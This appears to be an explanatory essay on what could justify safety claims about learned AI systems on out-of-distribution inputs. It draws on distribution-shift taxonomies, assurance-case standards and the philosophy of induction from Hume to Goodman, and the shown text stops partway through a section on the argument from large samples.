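# Justifying claims about how learned AI systems behave beyond their training data

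## The question and the terms it needs

A learned system is software whose behaviour a training procedure fits to data, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, the language models behind chatbots and much of the software in driverless cars are learned systems. People use these systems on inputs unlike anything in their training data, and some sign documents stating that the systems will be safe on those inputs. Philosophers, statisticians and safety engineers have all asked what could justify such a statement, but mostly in separate vocabularies, so stating the question exactly requires some definitions.

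*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example that shows most of the difficulty. A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using labelled photographs, all of which have a red top-left pixel. One rule that fits these photographs, the animal rule, is "cat or dog". Another, the pixel rule, is "cat or dog, reversed if the top-left pixel is not red". If the classifier is then shown photographs whose top-left pixel is yellow, the two rules give opposite answers.

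| Photograph | In the training data? | Animal rule | Pixel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | yes | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | yes | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | no | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | no | dog | cat |

The rules fit the training photographs equally well but disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is not. The animal rule outputs x. The pixel rule outputs x XOR y, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In training, y is always 0, so x XOR y equals x and the rules give the same answer. When the pixel is yellow, y is 1, so x XOR y equals 1 − x, the opposite answer. If the animal rule is correct, a classifier that has learned the pixel rule is wrong on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Aaronson and colleagues point out that this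 is true even if cats and dogs appear in the same proportions as in training.

Testing on held-back photographs, the usual check in machine learning, does not help, because those photographs have red pixels too. Collecting and labelling a few photographs with yellow pixels would help, but the pixel is only one of the things that never varied. If one person took all the photographs indoors with one camera, then "reversed if the camera is different" and "reversed if outdoors" fit just as well. Each of these rules needs its own test, and nobody can test "reversed from next January" until January.

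Almost anyone would still bet on the animal rule, because they know from outside the photographs that the colour of a dot in the corner of a picture has no bearing on what animal is in it. With different knowledge, they would bet on the pixel rule. Suppose an archivist had put a yellow dot on exactly those pictures whose captions she had swapped, and the classifier's job was to reproduce the captions. Then the pixel rule would be right, and the training photographs would look exactly as they do now.

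### Distributions, and two ways of leaving them

Every training collection comes from some process, such as a camera, a hospital's scanner or a trawl of the web. The *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which that process produces different inputs and labels, and the collection is a finite sample from it. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. In the example, the support contains many photographs that nobody has taken yet, all with a red pixel.

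An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a process other than the one that produced the training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as a difference between training and use in the joint probabilities of the input X and its label Y. It also notes that the term OOD alone does not identify what has changed. For a system that acts in an environment, the change could be in the starting conditions, the sensors, the way the environment responds, the reward, or several of these.

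A change of process can present familiar inputs in new proportions, or present inputs that never occurred in training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets to study such changes. They treat data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, and write the training distribution as P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + …, where P₁ is the distribution within the first domain and q₁ is that domain's share. In a *subpopulation shift*, every domain seen in use was also in training, and only the shares change. In *domain generalization*, the domains seen in use are new. For example, a tumour-detection model trains on tissue slides from some hospitals and is then used on slides from another, or a wildlife-recognition model trains on pictures from some camera traps and is then used on pictures from others.

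*Contextures* (2025) instead separates the two kinds of change by whether the support of the new distribution lies inside that of the old one or may contain inputs outside it. The two distinctions do not quite match, since a slide from a new hospital may be one that an old hospital could equally well have produced. Some cases are also not easy to classify. Koh and colleagues mention domains that are present in training but very rare, and one of their datasets deliberately combines both kinds of change, using satellite images from new years but familiar regions.

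New proportions alone can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. Suppose the example is changed so that 95 in 100 cats have a red pixel and 95 in 100 dogs have a yellow one. A classifier that ignores the animal and labels every red-pixel photograph a cat and every yellow-pixel photograph a dog scores 95 percent. If the association is equally strong in the opposite direction in new photographs, it scores 5 percent, even though every combination of animal and pixel occurred in training. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) calls the breaking of such an accidental link a correlation shift, and contrasts it with a diversity shift, in which the new inputs come from a region of the input space unseen in training. The original example is a diversity shift because its pixel never varied in training and so could not correlate with anything.

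Dimitriadis and colleagues specify that in a diversity shift the process that generates the data stays the same, and *Contextures* likewise assumes that the correct answer for each input is fixed. Neither condition favours the animal rule, because x XOR y is a fixed function too. If the pixel rule is the correct one, it was correct all along, and the red pixels hid this.

Usage of *out-of-distribution* (OOD) varies. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it for inputs outside the in-distribution set, so a change in proportions alone would not count. The wider sense, which covers both cases, is safer for anyone who has to sign a claim, because either kind of change can ruin a system's performance. *Extrapolation* is a narrower term for a prediction or claim about inputs outside the range that the data cover, such as any answer about a yellow-pixel photograph.

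It is easy to name what the training data lacked in the cats and dogs example, but harder to do so for large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes their training mixtures as usually opaque, which makes it hard to state exactly which distributions they cover. More things also count as a change, including a new dialect, a new law, an unfamiliar software tool, or a hostile style of prompt. The conditions of use keep changing too, because users adapt their prompts to the model's output and developers continue to fine-tune the model.

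### Arguments, proofs and assurance

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Assume that the correct label is simply the animal in the picture, and consider this argument:

> The classifier labels every red-pixel photograph correctly. Therefore it labels every yellow-pixel photograph correctly.

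The argument is not valid, because a classifier that follows the pixel rule makes the premise true and the conclusion false. It becomes valid if we add the premise that *recolouring the pixel changes neither the correct label nor the classifier's answer*. If we recolour the yellow pixel in any photograph red, the classifier is right about the recoloured picture, by the original premise. By the added premise, the yellow-pixel photograph has the same correct label and gets the same answer, so the classifier is right about it too.

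That makes the argument valid, but the training record does not settle whether it is sound. The original premise is about all red-pixel photographs, and the record contains only a finite number of them. It also contains no photograph with a pixel of another colour. A *background premise* is an assumption about the world that somebody must add before the data entail or support a conclusion.

The added premise has two parts, which need different kinds of support. The first is that the network's output never changes with the top-left pixel. This could be shown by *verification*, which is proof, usually by computer, that a program or network has a stated mathematical property. The proof would need no photographs. The second part is that the correct label never changes with the top-left pixel. This is a claim about cats, dogs and the people who label them, so supporting it requires evidence about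 them.

Engineers who have to vouch for a system have their own vocabulary for this, set out in the 15026 series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. The first part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), now in its second edition, defines *assurance* as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The confidence can be that the system as specified meets real-world needs, that the system as built and operated meets its specification, or both. Verifying a property of the network bears on whether the system meets its specification, but not on whether the specification meets real-world needs.

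An *assurance claim* is a statement, offered with grounds, that a system has or will keep a property such as safety. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement about an unambiguously defined property. The claim must set limits on the property's value and on the uncertainty about that value, and must apply for some duration under stated conditions. "The classifier is safe" would not meet these requirements. A claim about a classifier in an animal shelter might be "with 95 percent confidence, the system will mislabel at most one in a hundred of the photographs that the shelter's own camera takes over the next two years".

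A system's *operating domain* is the set of stated conditions under which people are meant to use it. People choose the operating domain, whereas the training distribution depends on where the data came from, so the two may differ. The shelter could limit the domain to red-pixel photographs and exclude the yellow ones. A person or device would then have to check every incoming picture, and the classifier would be useless for the excluded ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a medical example of the same tradeoff, in which a classifier returns no judgment for any image from a new scanner. It makes no errors on those images, but it doesn't help with them either. Whether that counts as success depends on which property the claim is about.

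An *assurance case* is a structured argument from evidence to an assurance claim, and engineers call it a *safety case* when the claim is about safety. The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition became stricter between its 2019 and 2025 editions. The 2019 edition, as quoted in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025), required systematic argumentation with its underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. The 2025 edition requires a "convincing and sound argument" and defines "sound" in the logician's sense given above. Taken literally, this permits guesswork only in the premises, which must still be true, or within the margin of uncertainty that the claim itself allows.

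Hafver and colleagues, most of whom work at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, sketch a small case of this kind for a learned system that finds cracks in images. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. They take as measured that the tool's hit rate on a set of test images matches an expert's hit rate on the same images. They need a justification for using this measured claim in place of the top claim. Part of that justification is a background premise, much like the one about the pixel, that the test images are distributed like the images from actual inspections. They assume this for the purposes of the paper.

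Hafver and colleagues do not assume away every doubt. Experts might find more cracks by examining the structure itself than by looking at pictures of it, in which case matching the experts on pictures would prove too little. A *defeater* is a reason for doubt that, if it held, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of argument. Hafver and colleagues have no strong grounds for dismissing this one, so they mark it "uncertain". Under their rules, the top claim then becomes uncertain too, however good the test results were.

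### The question

What must somebody add to the training record to justify the animal rule and a safety claim based on it? With that addition, is the step from the record to the claim a proof or an induction?

Proof in this sense is *demonstrative inference*, in which the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, though Hume and other older authors use the term more narrowly. In *inductive inference*, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The repaired argument about the pixel shows why the two halves of the question belong together. The added premise makes the step demonstrative, so the remaining doubt is about whether that premise is true and how anyone came to know it.

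People answer this question in very different ways. Philosophers argue over whether any extrapolation could ever be logically required. Mathematicians prove theorems about what can and cannot be inferred from a sample, including one by Aaronson and colleagues about rules that use only a few features. Computer scientists verify properties of finished networks. Others count failures in testing and in use, or deliberately change the data and measure the effect on performance. Safety engineers combine such results in assurance cases, and the companies that build the largest AI models publish safety reports on those models. In each case, one has to ask what the evidence establishes and which background premise it depends on.

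## How philosophers have distinguished demonstrative from inductive inference

### Aristotle, Hume and Peirce

Aristotle contrasted the syllogism, whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, with induction (*epagōgē*), which goes from particular cases to a universal claim. He called a syllogism a demonstration when it yields scientific knowledge because its premises are true and explain the conclusion. His *Topics* gives an example of induction: the skilled pilot is the most effective pilot and the skilled charioteer is the most effective charioteer, so in general the skilled man is the best at his task.

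An induction in this sense can also be deductively valid. Norton's *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002) reconstructs an example from Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*. Men, horses, mules and so on are long-lived, and they have no bile, so all animals without bile are long-lived. The conclusion could be false, because some other bileless animal might die young. Aristotle therefore adds that these animals are the only ones without bile, which makes the argument valid. Later logicians called an induction *perfect* when the list of cases was complete and *imperfect* when it was not. A perfect induction about a classifier would need a list of every photograph it will ever receive, with its answer to each.

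David Hume, writing in 1739 and 1748, distinguished two kinds of reasoning by the propositions they deal with. Demonstrative reasoning deals with relations of ideas, such as the truths of arithmetic and geometry, which nobody can deny without contradiction. What Hume called "moral" or "probable" reasoning deals with matters of fact, such as that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing, which we can easily conceive to be false. He used this distinction to argue that no reasoning supports our habit of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

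Hume's interpreters disagree about what he meant by "demonstrative", and whether anyone can demonstrate a prediction depends on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out three readings. They give different verdicts on an argument like this one, about the animal shelter's camera:

> Every photograph from the shelter's camera has a red top-left pixel. The next photograph will come from the shelter's camera. Therefore the next photograph will have a red top-left pixel.

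Wesley Salmon, among others, took "demonstrative" to mean deductively valid. In that sense the shelter argument is demonstrative, even though its premises and conclusion are all matters of fact. Accepting both premises and denying the conclusion would be contradictory, although a yellow pixel in the next photograph would involve no contradiction by itself. On this reading, Hume was wrong to hold that a demonstration can establish only what nobody can conceive to be false.

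Samir Okasha and others take a demonstrative argument to be a valid argument with *a priori* premises, meaning premises we can know without observation. The shelter argument fails this test because somebody had to examine the camera. Hume seems to have thought that a priori premises are necessarily true. If so, whatever follows validly from them is also necessarily true, and nobody can demonstrate what colour a pixel will be.

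David Owen and Don Garrett argue that Hume's distinction had little to do with deductive form. In light of their work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets demonstrative reasoning as any a priori reasoning that establishes something whose denial is a contradiction. An example might be seeing that if A is to the right of B, then B is to the left of A, which takes neither observation nor a syllogism. The shelter argument fails this test too. So a prediction about unseen inputs can be demonstrative only in the first, deductive sense, and only with at least one premise that comes from experience.

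In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Probability of Induction*, divided inferences by what their conclusions add. In an *explicative* inference, the premises already contain the facts in the conclusion, though these may have escaped attention. The conclusion of an *ampliative* inference adds new facts, as when someone who has seen the tide rise a number of times concludes that it will rise the next time. McCaskey (2020), in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, traces the distinction to Kant, who applied it only to single judgments. William Hamilton supplied the two English terms in 1846, and Peirce extended them to inferences.

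McCaskey points out that the extension is too broad. The conclusion of "Roses are red; Socrates is a man; therefore goats are immortal" goes beyond its premises, but nobody would count the argument as a respectable induction. Modern writers therefore add that the premises must give some good reason to believe the conclusion, which leaves open what counts as a good reason.

### Criteria for sorting arguments

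In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, Timothy Shanahan collects logic textbooks' definitions of the two kinds of argument and finds that the definitions conflict. Textbooks usually present the distinction as settled.

By one common definition, an argument is deductive if the speaker intends the premises to be conclusive, and inductive if the speaker intends them only to make the conclusion probable. Shanahan's example is "Dom Pérignon is a champagne; so, it is made in France". Someone who knows that champagne comes only from one French region will think the premise conclusive, while someone who uses the word for any fizzy wine will think it only a good reason. The same words are then both a deductive and an inductive argument, unless we count a separate argument for each speaker. A teacher who writes the argument on a blackboard without any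 view of its strength has produced neither kind. The definition also implies that a confident speaker cannot be wrong about the type of argument. "It has rained nearly every day this month, so it will for sure rain tomorrow" is deductive if the speaker believes that the premise guarantees the conclusion.

Classifying an argument by what the arguer *claims* for the premises avoids having to guess what the arguer thinks, but few people say how strong they take their reasons to be. Govier (2018), in *The Great Divide*, shows the difficulty with exercises from Irving Copi's logic textbook, which defined deductive arguments this way. In one exercise, Adam Smith argues that a gardener who works his own land should receive a landlord's rent, a farmer's profit and a labourer's wages. Copi classifies the argument as deductive because it appeals to principles of equity. Govier objects that this appeal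 has no bearing on whether Smith claimed his reasons were conclusive.

Other textbooks classify an argument by what it purports to do. Brian Skyrms objected that people, not arguments, have aims. Looking for the aim in the argument's wording instead can mislead. In one of Shanahan's examples, the premises are that every day this month has been wet and that, if so, there will probably be rain today, and the conclusion is that there will probably be rain today. This argument is valid despite the two uses of "probably".

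A more objective criterion is how the premises bear on the conclusion. In a deductive argument they make it necessary, and in an inductive one they make it only probable. Since necessity here amounts to validity, every deductive argument is valid by definition, and there is no such thing as a bad one. That is awkward for an argument like this:

> If the classifier has learned the animal rule, it labels every red-pixel photograph correctly. It does label every red-pixel photograph correctly. Therefore it has learned the animal rule.

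Logicians call this form *affirming the consequent*. It is a fallacy, because a classifier that has learned the pixel rule would make both premises true. Most teachers of logic would call it an invalid deductive argument, but under the criterion it must be either an inductive argument or, as Salmon held, a fallacy that belongs to neither kind.

McCaskey objects to this criterion for a different reason. He imagines scientists who spend a year studying a chemical process that occasionally fails. On the 366th day, working exactly as before, they discover that a particular isotope causes the failures and can now state a law without exceptions. By the modern definition, they would have to say that their methods had been deductive all along.

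### Whether there are only two kinds

Govier doubts that every argument is either demonstrative or inductive. In her example, a husband reminds his wife that she promised to help paint the kitchen. He is giving a reason, but he probably has no view on whether it is conclusive, and it sounds odd to say that the promise makes it "probable" that she should help. Other examples are arguments from consistency ("you treated that case this way, so treat this similar case the same way") and what theorists of argument call *conductive* arguments, in which several independent reasons support a conclusion but none is enough alone. Such arguments are common in ethics, law and philosophy, and they count as inductive only if the word covers every argument that isn't demonstrative.

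Her doubt applies more strongly to the judgment that it is acceptable for a classifier to mislabel one photograph in a hundred than to the prediction that it will mislabel at most that many. The prediction is an empirical claim, to which probabilities apply naturally, whereas somebody must reach the judgment by weighing reasons of different kinds.

Skyrms and David Hitchcock proposed classifying the *standards* by which we judge arguments, rather than the arguments themselves. Shanahan ends with a similar proposal, in the form of a procedure. We first ask whether the argument is valid. If it is, we ask whether its premises are true. If it isn't, we ask whether the premises would make the conclusion probable, and then whether they are true. We don't have to decide in advance what type of argument it is. The argument that affirms the consequent is invalid. How probable its premises would make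 its conclusion depends on how many other rules would also have labeled the red-pixel photographs correctly, and on how likely training was to produce one of them.

Govier objects that this only moves the problem. Hitchcock's list of inductive standards covers arguments by analogy, inferences from samples, controlled experiments and the weighing of reasons, and she sees little that these have in common. This is a fair objection to treating inductive strength as a single standard, but validity remains a definite one. It therefore makes sense to ask first whether a safety claim follows validly from the evidence. If it doesn't, we learn very little about how well the evidence supports the claim from calling the inference "inductive".

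### What new premises can undo

Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid, a property called *monotonicity*. If a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion C, then Γ together with any further premises Δ also entails C. This is because C is true in every situation where everything in Γ is true, and those situations include every one where everything in both Γ and Δ is true.

Inductive support lacks this property. Suppose a classifier has labelled 990 of 1,000 photographs correctly, which seems a good reason to expect it to label the next one correctly. Now add a second premise, that the next photograph was taken at night and the classifier mislabelled 9 of the 12 night photographs among the 1,000. The first premise is still true, but the relevant success rate has dropped from 99 percent to 25 percent. A third premise, that someone lit the scene with a floodlight, might restore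 the original expectation.

Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, gives an example from physics. If physicists find the speed of light constant wherever they can measure it, they have good inductive grounds to call it a universal constant. But a later measurement in an intense gravitational field might show a different speed, and they would then have to give up the conclusion even though the earlier measurements were all correct. Norton adds that their original judgment would still have been proper on the evidence they had.

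New evidence can also defeat a conclusion reached by a valid argument, but it does so by showing that a premise is false. If the shelter's camera produces a photograph with a yellow pixel, the shelter argument is still valid but no longer sound. Someone who relies on either kind of argument has to watch for evidence against its premises, but with an inductive argument they must also watch for facts that change what the premises support without making any of them false.

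Some textbooks distinguish deductive from inductive arguments by calling an argument deductive if no new premise can strengthen or weaken it. Shanahan remarks that we would then have to evaluate an argument before we could classify it. This is a problem only for those who want to classify arguments first. Logicians have also built formal systems, called nonmonotonic logics, in which adding a premise can require withdrawing an earlier conclusion, so a precise set of rules does not guarantee monotonicity.

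### Demonstrative and eliminative induction

Scientists sometimes deduce a general law from data by adding a premise more general than the law itself. This form of argument is called *demonstrative induction*. In Norton's simplest example, the premise "these ravens are black" does not by itself entail that all ravens are black, but it does if we add that the biology of ravens requires them all to have the same colour. The conclusion is more general than the data and less general than the biological claim. Norton credits Jon Dorling's article *Demonstrative Induction* (1973) with showing that the form has been important in the history of physics.

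*Eliminative induction* is closely related. It starts from a premise that lists the possibilities and uses the data to eliminate all but the true one. The ravens argument takes this form if we restate the biological premise as "either all ravens are black, or all ravens are white, or all ravens are brown", and so on for every other colour. One black raven then rules out every option but the first.

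The cats and dogs example works in the same way. Suppose we know that the correct rule is either the animal rule or the pixel rule. A single correctly labelled photograph of a cat with a yellow pixel is enough to tell us which, because the animal rule gives "cat" and the pixel rule gives "dog". If the label is "cat", the animal rule must be correct, and the answer for every other photograph follows. This conclusion depends on the list of possible rules being complete. If "reversed if outdoors" were also possible, and the new photograph was taken indoors, the label would not rule it out.

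A straight line shows how much a premise about the form of a relation can add to the data. Suppose that a quantity y depends on x, and that we have measured y = 3 at x = 1 and y = 5 at x = 2. We want to know y at x = 100, far outside the range of the data. Add the premise that the relation is linear over the whole range from 1 to 100, so that y = a + bx for some fixed a and b. The measurements give

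a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 5,

so b = 2 and a = 1. At x = 100, y must be 201. This is an extrapolation, and it is also a demonstrative inference.

Without the premise, the two measurements put no limit on the answer. For any number c, the curve

y = 1 + 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through both points, because the last term is zero at x = 1 and at x = 2. At x = 100 it gives y = 201 + 9,702c, which can be any number at all, depending on c. A third measurement of y = 7 at x = 3 would rule out every curve in this family except the straight line. It would leave the curves with an extra term c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which also fit all three points. A third measurement of y = 8 would show that the relation is not linear. More data can therefore refute the premise, but no finite number of exact measurements can prove it.

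The premise also does not remove measurement error, whose effect on the prediction grows with distance from the readings. If each of the first two readings could be off by 0.1 in either direction, linearity entails only that y at x = 100 lies between 181.3 and 220.7.

Isaac Newton used an argument of this kind to find how the sun's attraction weakens with distance. Norton's reconstruction starts from the assumption that the force at distance r is proportional to 1/r^(3−N) for some positive N. Newton proved that a planet in a nearly circular orbit then goes from its farthest point from the sun to its next farthest point in 360/√N degrees. Astronomers had observed that the planets' ellipses stay fixed in space, so this angle is 360 degrees. It follows that N = 1 and that the force is proportional to 1/r². Even a small difference in the law would be noticeable, because if the force were proportional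 to 1/r^2.1, so that N = 0.9, the ellipse would turn by about 19 degrees with every orbit.

How far the conclusion extends depends on how we read the general premise. If one power law is assumed to hold throughout the space around the sun, observations of a single planet fix the force everywhere in that space. If the law is assumed only for the region through which that planet moves, the same observations fix the force only there. Any extension to distances where no one had observed a planet therefore comes from the broader premise rather than from the observations. Norton is unsure which version Newton would have endorsed.

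Norton's favourite example is from early quantum theory. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the radiation from hot bodies, and its derivation relied on the strange assumption that energy comes only in the amounts 0, hν, 2hν, 3hν and so on, where ν is the frequency and h a constant. This showed that the assumption would account for the measurements, but not that every less strange assumption would fail to. In 1911 and 1912 Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré reasoned from the measurements to the assumption. Their main general premise was that the radiation consists of a great many parts that exchange energy in equilibrium and settle into the most probable arrangement. Exactly Planck's energy levels followed when his formula was taken as the evidence. Some discontinuity at zero energy still followed from the much weaker evidence that the total energy is finite.

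Norton thinks this case is strong because the general premise assumes little and because physicists had trouble rejecting it. James Jeans tried to reject it by denying that the radiation was in equilibrium, but he could not reconcile that denial with both the measurements and the known behaviour of electric charges. He eventually became a leading advocate of quantum theory.

Norton also gives an example of a weak argument with the same logical form. In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle assumed that the universe looks the same on a large scale at every place and every time. Together with the observation that the galaxies are moving apart, this implies that new matter must constantly appear, since otherwise the universe would become emptier. The argument is valid, but the three had only a plausibility argument for such a strong premise. For Norton, this made the argument weak even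 before astronomers refuted the theory, chiefly by discovering the cosmic background radiation.

### Rewriting an induction as a deduction

Richard Whately proposed in 1826 that every induction, like the ravens argument, can be turned into a deduction by adding a premise, and John Stuart Mill took up the idea. According to McCaskey, they treated each induction as a syllogism with an unstated premise that nature is uniform. Norton thinks this premise is useless because it entails nothing in particular if stated vaguely, and any precise version is false, since many things vary.

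Magnus (2008), in *Demonstrative Induction and the Skeleton of Inference*, argues that we can make any argument valid by adding the statement "if these premises are true, then so is this conclusion". We can also rewrite a deductive argument as an inductive one by starting from the evidence for its premises. For example, a deduction in physics might start from the premise that the speed of light is invariant, but physicists reached that premise from plainer reports, such as "the needle points to 11". An argument that starts from those reports contains an ampliative step. Magnus concludes that scientific inference is by nature neither deductive nor inductive, since we can write the same inference either way.

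We cannot turn everything into premises, however. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q" but refuses to accept Q until Achilles adds "if P, and if P then Q, then Q" as a further premise. The tortoise accepts that premise but then demands another, and so on without end. At some point we have to apply a rule. We can choose how much of an inference to state as premises and how much to leave to rules, but in Magnus's view this choice does not change the risk.

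Suppose two people both have the measurements 3 and 5. One adds the premise that the relation is linear and deduces 201. The other also predicts 201, but by following the rule "given two points, expect any further point to lie on the line through them", without adding a premise. If the true value is 150, both are wrong. The first person's deduction is valid, but it gives no extra protection against error.

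Norton accepts that the risk remains and that we usually need ampliative inference to support the general premise, but he thinks the rewriting makes the risk easier to assess. Biologists can investigate whether ravens must all have the same colour, which is much easier than investigating whether the rule "infer from the instances to the generalisation" is reliable.

Magnus replies that this would be an advantage only if scientists judged premises better than they judge rules, and he knows of no evidence that they do. In discussing Norton's later work on induction, he also separates the question of whether to use a premise or a rule from the question of whether it should be general or specific to the subject. The ravens comparison is weak because it changes both at once, setting a specific premise against a general rule. The rule "from the colour of one raven, infer the colour of all" is just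 as specific as the premise, and we could use the same biological research to judge whether to trust it. The advantage Norton describes seems to come from being specific, and a valid form adds little.

The choice of premise therefore matters more than the rewriting. In the cats and dogs case, we could make the inference to yellow-pixel photographs valid by adding "if the classifier is right about every red-pixel photograph, it is right about every yellow-pixel one", but that only restates the inference we are trying to justify. The earlier premise, that recolouring the pixel changes neither the correct label nor the classifier's answer, also makes the inference valid, and it gives us two separate claims to check.

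A valid argument can also mislead, because its general premise may be false. Norton's survey gives the example of argon. One sample of argon has an atomic weight of 39.9, and all samples of an element have the same atomic weight, so all argon has an atomic weight of 39.9. Chemists had excellent grounds for the general premise until they discovered isotopes, which are forms of one element with different atomic weights. The conclusion still holds for natural samples, which contain the isotopes in much the same proportions, but it can fail for samples of artificially separated isotopes. The survey's claim at one point that the inductive risk in good demonstrative inductions "had evaporated" is therefore too strong.

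Even the claim that a conclusion is merely *probable* needs a premise. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce held that the theory of probability gives an inductive conclusion no definite probability unless we add an assumption that "really renders the reasoning deductive". Suppose the shelter wants to calculate, from a thousand labelled photographs, how likely it was to see so few errors if the true error rate were above one in a hundred. It needs a premise about how those photographs were chosen, for instance that each was an independent random draw from the ones its camera takes. The figure then follows mathematically. To apply the result to next year's photographs, the shelter needs the further premise that they will come from the same distribution, which it cannot establish by any calculation on this year's photographs.

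## Philosophical arguments on whether extrapolation can be compelled

### Hume's dilemma

The shelter's premise that next year's photographs will come from the same distribution as this year's is a modern case of the assumption that Hume examined. In his example, every loaf of a certain appearance that a person has eaten has been nourishing, and they expect the same of the next one. Hume asked what argument could take them from the past loaves to the next, and concluded that there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reasoning in eight premises, which for the case of bread are roughly these:

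1. Every argument is either demonstrative or probable.
2. The step from past loaves to the next loaf presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones (the *uniformity principle*).
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. Denying the uniformity principle involves no contradiction.
5. Every probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle.
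6. No argument may presuppose its own conclusion.
7. Without an argument for the uniformity principle, there is no chain of reasoning from past loaves to the next one.
8. Without such a chain of reasoning, nobody is justified in the expectation about the next loaf.

Premises 3 and 4 rule out a demonstrative argument for uniformity, in Hume's narrow sense of "demonstrative". We can imagine without contradiction a loaf that looks like all the others but poisons whoever eats it. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning make a similar point about algorithms.

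Premises 5 and 6 exclude an argument from experience. The obvious one is that uniformity has held so far, since our expectations about bread came true yesterday and the day before. This supports an expectation about tomorrow only if tomorrow will resemble yesterday, which is the point at issue. A company that argues "our last six models behaved in use as they did in testing, so the seventh will too" likewise assumes what it needs to show, which is that the seventh will resemble the first six in this respect.

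James Van Cleve and David Papineau think this circle is harmless. The argument "inductions have mostly succeeded, so inductions mostly succeed" is *rule-circular*, meaning that it uses the rule it supports but does not include its conclusion among its premises. But a perverse rule can support itself in the same way. A *counterinductivist* expects whatever has usually happened to stop happening. His predictions have mostly failed, so by his own rule he should expect them to succeed from now on. Papineau concedes that the argument for induction cannot persuade a sceptic, and he values it only as a check that our beliefs are consistent with each other.

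Hume argued that custom, a kind of natural instinct, makes us expect the next loaf to be nourishing. He thought this instinct might even serve us better than reasoning would. Scholars therefore disagree about whether he accepted premise 8 or was only describing how the mind works. Most later readers have read him as a sceptic about induction.

### Goodman's "grue"

Even if we accept the uniformity principle, we do not know what to expect, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. A 39-year-old has been under 40 on every birthday so far but will turn 40 on the next.

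In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point precise. He chose a future time t and called an object *grue* if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, since t has not yet come, also grue. The rule "all observed emeralds have had this property, so all emeralds have it" therefore leads both to "all emeralds are green" and to "all emeralds are grue". An emerald first examined after t should be green according to the first conclusion and blue according to the second.

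Goodman's problem is separate from Hume's, which was why we should expect any regularity to continue. Even if we are certain that some regularity will continue, we still have to decide which one, because "emeralds stay green" and "emeralds stay grue" are both regularities and both fit every observation before t. The pixel rule has the same structure, with the colour of a pixel in place of a date.

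A natural reply is that we should prefer the "green" hypothesis because it is simpler, since the definition of "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. Goodman answered that this depends on the language we start from. Let *bleen* mean blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. It means grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t.

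The cats and dogs example shows the symmetry algebraically. The animal rule outputs x, which stands for the animal, and the pixel rule outputs x XOR y, where y stands for the pixel's colour. If we define z = x XOR y, we can describe every photograph by z and y without losing information, because x = z XOR y. In this description the pixel rule outputs z alone, while the animal rule outputs z XOR y and so depends on the pixel. Which rule is simpler therefore depends on the description we choose. Aaronson and colleagues turn the preference for rules that use few features into a theorem, but that preference also requires a prior choice of features.

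Richard Swinburne thought the two languages still differed, because we can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell whether it is grue. Similarly, someone who covers the corner of a photograph with a thumb can still tell x but not z. This gives people a reasonable ground to favour the animal rule, but it depends on how people look at photographs, and a network that takes in every pixel at once need not process them the same way. It also does not make the animal rule true, since z is the right answer in the archivist's collection, with its swapped captions.

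Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. We extend "green" rather than "grue" to new cases because people have a record of successful predictions with "green" but not with "grue". This appeal to past success raises Hume's question again. It also helps little with the features inside a neural network, which have no history of use in people's predictions. W. V. Quine proposed instead that green things form a *natural kind* and grue things do not. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, objects that we have no general account of natural kinds, and that scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories.

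### The argument from large samples

Donald Williams in 1947 and David Stove in 1986 argued that arithmetic is enough to make induction reasonable. They claimed only that the premises of an induction make its conclusion probable, so our ability to imagine a poisonous loaf of bread is not an objection to their argument.

Their argument starts from a fact about counting. Suppose some proportion of a large population has a certain property. In at least 95 percent of all possible samples of 2,500 members, the proportion with the property is within two percentage points of the population's. This is true whatever the population's proportion is, and however large the population.

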